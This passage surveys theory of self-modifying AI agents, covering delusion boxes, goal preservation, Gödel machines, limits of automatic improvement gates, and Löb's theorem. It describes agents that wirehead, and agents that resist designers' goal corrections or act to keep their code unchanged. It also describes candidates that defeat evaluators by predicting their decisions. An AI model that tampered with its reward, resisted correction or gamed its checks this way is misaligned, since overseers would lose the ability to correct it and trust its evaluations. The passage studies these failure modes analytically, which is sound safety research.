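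In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model this possibility with a "delusion box". Every percept passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and the agent can program the box to change the percepts. A reward-seeking agent would set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step.

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it could get without using the box if it has one. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, since rewards never exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

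$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r=0.7$, a probability above about 0.77 is enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is this confident. They argue that agents seeking particular observations or correct predictions would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it constantly, because it learns little about the world from observations it writes itself. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

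In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) look for similar shortcuts in a series of agents, starting with AIXI, each more closely connected to its environment than the last. An agent that can reach more of its own parts has more places where it could interfere with its reward.

As a remedy, Hibbard proposes that the agent calculate utility from its learned model of the environment instead of directly from its percepts. In one of his examples, a variable in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its previous action matches the variable, and 0 otherwise. If it observes the variable, it can match it on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it has to guess and averages only 0.5, so it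 has a reason to keep its percepts accurate.

Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without looking. The designers must also describe the goal in terms that match something in the learned model. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports Hibbard's basic distinction. A utility function that depends only on the environment's inner state gives the agent no incentive to deceive itself, but one that depends on the reward signal gives it a strong incentive.

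### When the environment responds to the agent's code

The second premise fails if the environment can detect a rewrite. Ring and Orseau's 2011 companion paper on self-modification and mortality lets the environment read the agent's code but not change it. In a thought experiment that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* credits to Ring and Orseau, an agent can get an extremely high reward only by turning itself into a program that can do nothing except repeat a default action.

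Suppose the agent's goal is reward, and it would get an average of 0.7 by refusing. If it is certain that the offer will bring a reward of 1 forever, a realistic agent accepts. It gives up all its abilities even though it judges the offer by its present goal and correctly predicts what its successor will do. If the offer might be false and a deceived agent would get nothing, the expected average reward from accepting is $q$, the probability that the offer is genuine, so the agent accepts if $q$ is above 0.7. If the offer turns out to be false, the successor cannot undo the change.

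Everitt and colleagues' model cannot represent this offer because it assumes that two agents with the same past actions and percepts face the same future, even if they have rewritten themselves differently. Hibbard likewise assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. These assumptions are hard to satisfy on a physical computer, where a rewrite may change how much power the machine uses or whether its operators trust it.

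Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code. In the case they analyze in most detail, the agent has a delusion box, and its program can only be the original or a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. As long as the original program remains in place, it can give itself a reward of 1. The optimal reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged.

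This outcome resembles the worst case for the hedonistic agent, but the reward-seeking agent reaches it without changing its goal. Ring and Orseau also argue that a survival-seeking agent will stop exploring in some environments. For example, if it becomes confident enough that an action makes the environment delete its program for one step, it will never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

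The boundary between rewriting oneself and acting on the world may not be clear. An agent that persuades its operator to install an update has changed its program through an ordinary action. In the model, every action has a separate part for rewriting, and a realistic agent knows exactly what that part will do. A robot that drives into a rock and damages its computer also changes its future policy, but it may not have known that it would. Everitt and colleagues consider learning about such consequences an important next step for the theory.

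### How small planning errors can grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. Their agent starts with a policy whose value, including the effects of all later rewrites, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They show that the agent's performance can later collapse even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

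The reason is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ lowers the value at step 1 by only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon$ at the start may therefore accept an expected loss at step $t$ of up to

$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;1\right\}$$

on the scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this limit doubles about every 6.6 steps.

Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of programs that comes close to the limit. One action always gives a utility of 1, and the other always gives 0. Each program replaces itself with the next one on a list. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first 44 programs take the good action, and all later ones take the bad action. Measured from the start, the loss from step 45 onwards is only $0.9^{44}\approx0.0097$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

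| Step | Loss in the example | Largest loss allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 11 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| 21 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 31 | 0.229 | 0.236 |
| 41 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 |

The loss here is the difference between the best value still available and the value of continuing along the chain. A more patient agent can deteriorate more slowly. The bound allows a total loss by step 460 with a discount factor of 0.99, but by step 8 with a factor of 0.5.

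Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with one that cannot rewrite itself and whose choices stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history, so that its loss never exceeds 0.01. In the chain, the second program exceeds this tolerance at step 2, with a loss of about 0.011. Rewriting causes harm here because it replaces a program that stays within the tolerance with one that does not. But a fixed policy that took the good action for 44 steps and then the bad one would deteriorate in the same way. Either kind of agent avoids this decline only if it stays close to optimal at every step, not just the first.

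The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents would decline this quickly. It also limits only the average loss over possible percepts, so a successor could, for instance, fail completely after a percept with probability 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0$, the bound gives the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, except that equality holds with probability 1 instead of after every sequence of percepts. The two statements differ only if the agent considers some percept impossible, since a successor's failure after such a percept would not lower expected value.

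The entire collapse reduces value by less than 0.01 under the agent's own discounting. But it matters to people who care about step 45 as much as step 1 and gave the agent a discount factor only to make planning easier.

Mistaken knowledge does less harm. Tětek and colleagues prove that a perfect planner whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 loses at most 0.02, as measured by the correct function. If its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most 0.01, its loss stays below about 0.17 with a discount factor of 0.9. These limits do not grow over time, because the agent still chooses successors that are optimal according to its own, nearly correct knowledge. If it also makes planning errors, the limit on its loss again includes the exponential term.

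An agent could try to avoid bad rewrites by requiring a proof that each one is safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that the agent's method of reasoning about successors could then be so powerful that it leads to contradictions and obviously bad rewrites, or too weak to approve obviously good ones.

### A preserved goal may be a bad one

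Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's initial utility function and assume that this function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, a realistic agent will preserve the mistake. Suppose the designers discover an error and want to install a corrected goal, which would lower the value under the present goal from 0.7 to 0.2. The realistic agent compares these two numbers, as in the chess example, so it has an incentive to resist the correction and would give up almost 0.5 in value to prevent it.

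The same problem can affect an agent that is supposed to learn its goal from people. If a realistic agent learns by changing its utility function, it will judge later versions of the function by the present one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a related problem, in which an agent's utility function becomes inconsistent with its own definition, and proposes a self-modeling agent to avoid it. An agent with a fixed rule for learning its goal could also interfere with the evidence so that the rule selects a goal that is easier to satisfy.

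Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may also remove their own exploration, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. In the earlier example with two doors, an agent that replaced Thompson sampling with the Bayes-optimal choice before picking a door would raise its expected value by 0.12. In an environment where the agent has more to learn, the same rewrite would remove the exploration that makes Thompson sampling asymptotically optimal.

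## Rewriting only after a proof or a test: Gödel machines and the limits of automatic checks

The goal-preservation theorem assumes that an agent knows exactly what every rewrite would do. A real program has to work this out before it changes itself, and its designers have to decide how much evidence is enough. The strictest requirement is a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

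### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that chooses the machine's actions. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. A rewrite can replace either program or both.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms stored in the machine's memory. They cover five subjects:

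- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- **Software:** what the memory contains at the start, including the proof searcher itself.
- **Environment:** which inputs can follow which outputs. These axioms may be weak, for example that the inputs come from some computable probability distribution.
- **Utility:** which inputs count as reward, what each computation costs, and how these add up to the machine's goal.
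- **Mathematics:** arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings.

The software axioms are not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, which ends at step $T$:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the content of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $\mu$ is the distribution that generates the inputs, and $t$ is the current step. Proof search uses up part of the machine's lifetime, so the utility function accounts for the time it takes.

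The searcher tests short proof-writing programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains at that moment. Every step in a proof is therefore valid. By recording its memory, the machine can use its observations in proofs and can find the result of a calculation by running it.

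Each proof technique has a starting probability $P$, and in phase $i$ of the search it runs for up to $2^iP$ steps. Suppose a technique has probability 1/1024 and needs 1,000 steps to write the required proof. It gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20, when it succeeds. Through phase 20, the search takes at most about two million steps, or about 2,000 times as many as the technique needs. For a given technique, this ratio stays below a fixed limit however long the proof takes.

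### The target theorem

The searcher accepts a replacement program when it has proved that switching to it at a specific time $t_1$ has higher utility than not switching:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\text{ with switch}=1,\;Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\text{ with switch}=0,\;Env(t_1)\big]$$

Schmidhuber calls this the target theorem. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. At $t_1$, the machine transfers control to the replacement, which may overwrite almost everything in memory.

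The right-hand side is the utility of continuing with the present software, which would keep searching for other replacements. Suppose that switching to program A now would bring a total reward of 60, but continuing would bring 80 because the searcher would soon find a better program B. The target theorem for A is then false. If the searcher would need most of the machine's life to find B, continuing might bring only 50, and the target theorem for A would be true.

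This comparison leads directly to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. The theorem covers any utility function that the axioms can express, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the machine rewrites itself because it has proved the target theorem, then starting the new program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later. This is because the machine can only switch or keep searching at $t_1$, and the option of searching already includes every replacement it might find later. The utility of the new program likewise includes the effects of any rewrites that program will make.

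The new program is therefore "globally optimal" only relative to what the machine's own searcher would go on to do, not relative to every possible program. The machine will adopt A even if a program worth 100 exists, as long as the searcher would not find that program in time.

The theorem also needs the axioms to be true, which consistency does not guarantee. Suppose the axioms in the earlier two-lever example include the false statement that the right lever always gives a reward of 1. The Gödel machine can then prove that it should switch to a program that pulls the right lever, and will earn nothing if that lever is broken. Once it records that the lever gave no reward, its axioms and observations contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions,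 because seeing an unlikely event does not contradict the claim that it is unlikely.

The guarantee is also relative to the utility function. A Gödel machine changes its utility function only if the change is better according to the current one, so it would preserve a mistaken goal, like the realistic agent in the previous section. It may also give up its abilities. For example, Schmidhuber points out that the machine may delete its proof searcher if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible.

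Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version in which a replacement only has to be at least as good as continuing unchanged. His example is an agent that has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now will do no harm and decide on the details later.

### Objections to requiring a proof

A Gödel machine has to ignore any rewrite whose usefulness it cannot prove, and some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then some true statements cannot be proved in it. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but replies that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That is true of people who insist on a proof from the same axioms, but engineers often adopt a change because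 it did well in tests.

Henry Rice proved a related theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide every case. Schmidhuber replies that a Gödel machine does not have to decide every case. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the few steps needed to install the change, even if nobody can calculate the utility of making the change or of leaving the subroutine as it is.

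Critics have also asked whether formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber answers that the axioms can include probability theory, so the machine can prove statements about expected reward. But the axioms must then contain enough information. Suppose they specify only that the environment is either L or R from the two-door example. A machine whose program goes right cannot prove that going left is better, because that would be false in R. If the axioms also give L a probability of 0.7, the machine can prove that going left raises its expected value from 0.3 to 0.7. This probability plays the same role as AIXI's prior and can be just as misleading.

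Finally, the search may take too long. A 100-bit proof technique has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the searcher may need about $10^{30}$ times as many steps as the technique itself. Schmidhuber replies that the machine, unlike AIXI*tl* (a computable relative of AIXI with a fixed proof searcher), can remove such delays by rewriting its searcher. However, it must use its original, slow searcher to find the proof for its first improvement.

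### A candidate that is good only if rejected

A Gödel machine is one kind of gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed rewrites. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved a limit on all automatic gates. They write $V(p,q)=1$ if the gate accepts replacing program $p$ with program $q$, and $V(p,q)=0$ if it rejects the change. With a score $J$ for how good a program really is, a gate can have two desirable properties:

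- **Soundness:** If the gate accepts $q$, then $J(q)>J(p)$.
- **Completeness:** If $J(q)>J(p)$, then the gate accepts $q$.

Moser and colleagues proved that no computable gate that always halts is both sound and complete, although a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Their proof uses a very simple score. $J(p)$ is 1 if program $p$, given the input 0, eventually outputs 1, and is 0 otherwise. Let the present program $p$ be one that outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. The candidate $q$ runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and then does the opposite of what would justify the gate's decision:

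| Gate's decision on $q$ | Output of $q$ | Is $q$ an improvement? | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | Soundness |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Completeness |

The candidate $q$ has to refer to itself, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that it can. The theorem states that for every computable program transformation $f$, there is a program $e$ that computes the same function as $f(e)$. Here $f$ turns any program $e$ into one that runs the gate on $(p,e)$ and reverses the answer, and $q$ is a program whose behavior $f$ leaves unchanged. Because the gate always halts, $q$ always produces an output.

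The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, such as expected reward in a random environment, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's once the present program is fixed. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They compare this to AI systems that learn to satisfy an evaluator without doing what the evaluator is meant to measure.

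*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves the related result that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify that it, or a modified successor, performs well enough across a distribution of tasks to count as generally intelligent.

### Searching, randomizing and hiding the gate

Automatic checking might be easier if it did not require judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives the code of a program that generates proposals. The searcher only has to return one improvement if the proposals include any, and otherwise report that it found none.

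This is also impossible in general. Take a generator that first proposes a program $q$ and then proposes only copies of $p$. The program $q$ runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns $q$, then $q$ is no better than $p$. If it returns a copy of $p$, that is not an improvement either. If it reports that it found nothing, it has missed $q$, which is then an improvement.

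Reflective oracles avoid a similar contradiction by answering at random, but randomness does not help a computable gate. Suppose a randomized gate always halts and is right about every candidate with probability at least 2/3. A deterministic program could try every possible sequence of the gate's coin tosses, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept the candidate whenever that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, and no such gate can exist.

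Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, and someone who sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. A gate that changes with experience still fails on some candidate in every state it can reach. The theorems do not apply to gates that consult a person, because those gates are not computable procedures.

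### Where the Gödel machine fits

In this classification, the Gödel machine is sound and incomplete if its axioms are true. Suppose it rejects any candidate for which it finds no proof of up to a million symbols. It then always reaches a decision, so it must fail on the candidate $q$ that does the opposite of what the decision implies. Since the machine is sound, it rejects $q$, so $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement. Writing out the whole calculation step by step gives a longer proof of this. Raising the limit would let the machine accept this candidate, but it would then miss another one.

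Even without a limit on length, the machine misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all provable improvements by listing all proofs. But no program can list all true improvements under the score $J$, because $J(p)$ may be 0 only because $p$ runs forever, and no program can confirm every such case. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would give a complete list, which is impossible.

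### Limited tests and a falling true score

Moser and colleagues also show how to recover both guarantees by changing what the gate measures. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can then try the first $B$ proposals, with a time limit on generating and testing each. With a million steps per test, 10,000 steps to generate each proposal and 100 proposals, it simulates at most 102 million steps, including a test of the present program. It finds an improvement in $J_T$ whenever one of these proposals is an improvement and the generator produces them all within the time limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the obstacle of Rice's theorem in the same way, by judging only behavior within a fixed number of simulated steps.

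The self-referring candidate no longer defeats the searcher. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, it must first run the searcher, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it scores 0 on the test. By that standard, the searcher is right to reject it. But the recovered guarantee covers only the test, and the searcher misses a true improvement because the candidate still outputs 1 later.

For agents that interact with an environment, the same method also requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, limited computing time at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are all computable fractions. If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether two expected rewards are exactly equal, but the gate can still accept changes that are better by a clear margin.

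A series of rewrites that all pass the test can also make a program steadily worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a simple construction in which the true score counts how many tasks a program eventually solves, and the test counts only those it solves within a time limit. With ten tasks, the successive versions perform as follows:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved late | Not solved | Test score | True score |
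|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one more task within the test's time limit and gives up on another. The test score rises at every step, so a gate that is sound and complete for the test accepts every version, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running most tests with a short limit and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. They leave open how quickly performance can decline if the program that proposes changes adapts to this schedule.

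### Classifiers and verifiers

A gate that cannot be perfect might still make few enough mistakes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that proposes an endless series of changes to its own parameters. At step $n$, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe one with probability $\mathrm{TPR}_n$, its true positive rate. Scrivens sets two conditions:

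$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty$$

The condition on $\delta_n$ keeps the expected number of unsafe changes finite. The condition on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ requires the gate to keep accepting safe changes, which rules out a gate that rejects everything.

The main impossibility theorem is about classifiers, which decide on the basis of measured features of a change. It makes these assumptions:

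- **Overlap:** Any set of feature values that safe changes can produce with positive probability can also come from unsafe changes, and no such values are too strong a sign of safety.
- **Stable distributions:** The features of safe and unsafe changes have the same distributions at every step.
- **Falling risk:** $\delta_n$ is at most $c/n^p$ for some constant $c$ and some $p>1$.
- **Continuous parameters:** The changes come from a continuous range, not a finite list.

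Under these assumptions, $\mathrm{TPR}_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$ for some constant $C$ and some $\beta$ below 1, so a gate that becomes stricter about unsafe changes must also accept fewer safe ones. For example, if $\delta_n=1/n^2$ and $\beta=3/4$, then $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at most $C/n^{1.5}$. Summed over all $n$, these bounds come to about $2.6C$, so the expected number of safe changes the gate accepts is finite.

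The theorem does not cover every schedule with a finite total risk. If $\delta_n$ falls more slowly, like $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, a classifier may be able to meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore calculates how many safe changes a classifier can accept in a limited number of steps. In his example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart, and the $\delta_n$ sum to 1. Over a million steps, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a verifier, which accepts only changes it can prove safe and would accept 500,000 if it accepted a change at half of the steps. The classifier's total depends heavily on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. With the curves three standard deviations apart, the same formula gives about 40,000.

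Scrivens's simplest verifier starts from parameters that are known to be safe in a given set of situations. Suppose that with these parameters a robot stays at least 1 meter from any obstacle, and that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts its path by at most $10d$ meters. Any change smaller than 0.1 is safe in those situations, because the robot still can't reach an obstacle, and the verifier accepts exactly these changes. It never accepts an unsafe change, so $\delta_n=0$, and it can keep accepting safe ones at a constant rate.

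This contrast depends more on what information each gate has than on the difference between classification and proof. A classifier that could measure the distance from the safe starting point could apply the same rule. The overlap assumption would be false for that distance, because no change smaller than 0.1 is unsafe. The second condition also counts accepted changes rather than progress. This verifier accepts only changes that stay close to the starting point, so the designers would have to verify a new starting point to go further.

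Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, by altering 147,456 added parameters. He counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed below twice its normal level. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. But he used samples to estimate the model's sensitivity to changes instead of proving a limit on it, so the claim that the verifier never accepts an unsafe change depends on this estimate. The 50 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

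### Programs that test instead of prove

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming problems. It keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

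These results come without a guarantee like Schmidhuber's. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent's higher coding score indicates that it is better at improving itself, and they warn that repeated changes could amplify unwanted behavior that the tests do not measure. The agents also cannot change the process that selects which versions to develop further. A successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), extends the method so that agents can rewrite the procedures that propose and apply changes.

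Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that the assumption about coding scores is weak in practice. They compared each agent's score with the best score its descendants later reached. On a set of 60 problems, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. Their own system judges an agent by its descendants' average success so far, and this measure had a correlation of 0.78. Starting from an agent that solved 40 percent of the problems, their system reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent, a difference of two problems.

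Wang and colleagues also prove that a program could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if an oracle gave it the true expected result of developing each agent further. This holds in a simplified setting where only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every rewrite uses the same amount. Their actual system only estimates those expected results, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

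A statistical guarantee can survive when tests replace proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate whose probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most a chosen level, such as 5 percent. The gate divides this 5 percent among all its tests. For instance, test number $k$ may have an error probability of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

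This allows 2.5 percent for the first test, about 0.8 percent for the second and 0.045 percent for the tenth. Over infinitely many tests, these allowances add up to exactly 5 percent. Each test needs new random data collected after the candidate is chosen, and the score that defines an improvement must stay the same.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the gate on the training of an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained the classifier further at three preset learning rates, which control how strongly the data change the model, and submitted the version that did best on a set of development images to the gate. The gate accepted the first change, which raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The second change had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it showed no gain in the gate's own test, so the gate rejected it.

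The guarantee does not ensure progress. Later tests need more data because they allow less error. One standard test needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 if it is the first in the series, 3,700 if it is the tenth and 6,300 if it is the thousandth. A gain of 0.01 requires 100 times as many. Wu and colleagues prove that if every test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes.

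They stress that this does not apply to every gate with a limited lifetime risk, because a gate can collect more data as it runs. Scrivens's result is limited in the same way, because it assumes features with a fixed amount of overlap. If every unsafe change fails some test by at least a fixed margin and every safe change passes it by a similar margin, longer tests can separate the two ever more clearly. Such a gate could meet both of his conditions without proving anything about the changes.

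Wu and colleagues also require that no accepted change can alter the tests or the record of how much error the gate has already allowed. A Gödel machine has no such protected part and may replace even its proof searcher, but it has difficulty approving a near-copy of itself because of Martin Löb's theorem about proofs.

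## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor that reasons the same way

An agent that acts only on proofs would have difficulty approving a slightly improved copy of itself, even though the copy will also act only on proofs. The agent would first have to prove that whatever the copy proves is true. Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

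"Tiling" refers to a pattern that repeats from one agent to the next. *Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as tiling if a predecessor and successor that both have them will avoid any self-modification that changes those properties.

### What a theory can prove about itself

Let $T$ be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. $T$ can express statements about its own proofs as statements about numbers. Write $T\vdash p$ when $T$ proves $p$, $\Box p$ for the statement inside $T$ that $T$ proves $p$, and $\bot$ for a contradiction such as $0=1$. The consistency of $T$ is then the statement $\neg\Box\bot$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency:

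$$\text{if }T\nvdash\bot,\text{ then }T\nvdash\neg\Box\bot$$

Löb's theorem is more general:

$$\text{if }T\vdash\Box p\to p,\text{ then }T\vdash p$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $p$, then $p$ is true" only when it can already prove $p$. Gödel's theorem is the case where $p$ is $\bot$, because $\Box\bot\to\bot$ means the same as $\neg\Box\bot$.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If $T$ could prove that a conjecture is true if it has a proof in $T$, then $T$ would also prove the conjecture itself. This applies even to a conjecture that is false but that nobody yet knows is false, although it seems safe to assert that such a conjecture is true if it has a proof.

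The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability:

- **Rule 1:** If $T$ proves $p$, then $T$ proves $\Box p$.
- **Rule 2:** $T$ proves $\Box(p\to q)\to(\Box p\to\Box q)$.
- **Rule 3:** $T$ proves $\Box p\to\Box\Box p$.

The proof also needs a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what Kleene's recursion theorem does for programs, supplies one with $T\vdash\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to p)$. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box p\to p$.

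1. $T$ proves $\psi\to(\Box\psi\to p)$, so by rules 1 and 2 it also proves $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box p)$.
2. By rule 3, $T$ proves $\Box\psi\to\Box\Box\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi\to\Box p$.
3. Combining this with $\Box p\to p$, $T$ proves $\Box\psi\to p$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
5. By rule 1, $T$ proves $\Box\psi$, and step 3 then gives $p$.

### Approving a successor

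Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the obstacle with a simple agent that has a fallback action and an untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes alternatives. The agent takes a proposed action only if the suggester supplies a valid proof in $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

The designers can trust this agent without knowing what the suggester will propose. The agent takes either the fallback or an action that $T$ proves is at least as good, and the designers believe that $T$ proves only true statements.

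Suppose one of the proposed actions installs a successor with the same design and the same theory. To approve it, the agent would like to repeat the designers' argument inside $T$:

1. The successor will take either its own fallback or an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, it is.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.
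4. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own, so installing the successor is at least as good as the agent's fallback.

The agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code and step 4 from suitable facts about the environment. Step 2 requires $T$ to prove $\Box G(a)\to G(a)$ for every action $a$, where $G(a)$ is the statement that $a$ is at least as good as the successor's fallback. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can do so only if it proves $G(a)$ for every action, which would make the fallback the worst option available.

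For example, the successor might be a delivery robot whose fallback, waiting, is worth 0.5, while driving into a river is worth 0. If $T$ proved step 2, it would also prove that driving into the river is at least as good as waiting. $T$ cannot avoid the problem by proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that $T$ cannot prove some statement would also prove that $T$ is consistent.

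The agent could still approve the successor if it could calculate exactly what the successor would do and check those actions directly. But an agent often wants a successor that can solve problems it cannot solve itself. Reasoning about such a successor is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a report on it by Fallenstein and Soares. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

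### Gödel machines that propose a near-copy

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent of this kind whose fallback is to leave itself unchanged. To switch to a near-copy that checks proofs with the same theory, the machine would have to prove step 2, which it cannot do.

The machine also has trouble comparing a rewrite with its fallback, which is to keep running a proof checker based on $T$. It must prove that the rewrite is strictly better. Since $T$ cannot prove its own consistency, the machine cannot rule out that the checker will accept a faulty proof that happens to select the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot show in this way that any rewrite is better than leaving itself alone.

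This defeats the general argument, but some individual rewrites can still be proved beneficial. Suppose the machine's axioms imply that no program can earn more than 0.9 without a certain repair, and that a new program will make the repair and earn at least 0.95 whatever it later proves. This comparison does not depend on $T$ being consistent. Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine may be harder to justify this way, because the value of each version depends on the later rewrites it will accept.

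Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why an agent that cannot formally trust its own reasoning should value its continued existence.

### The procrastination paradox

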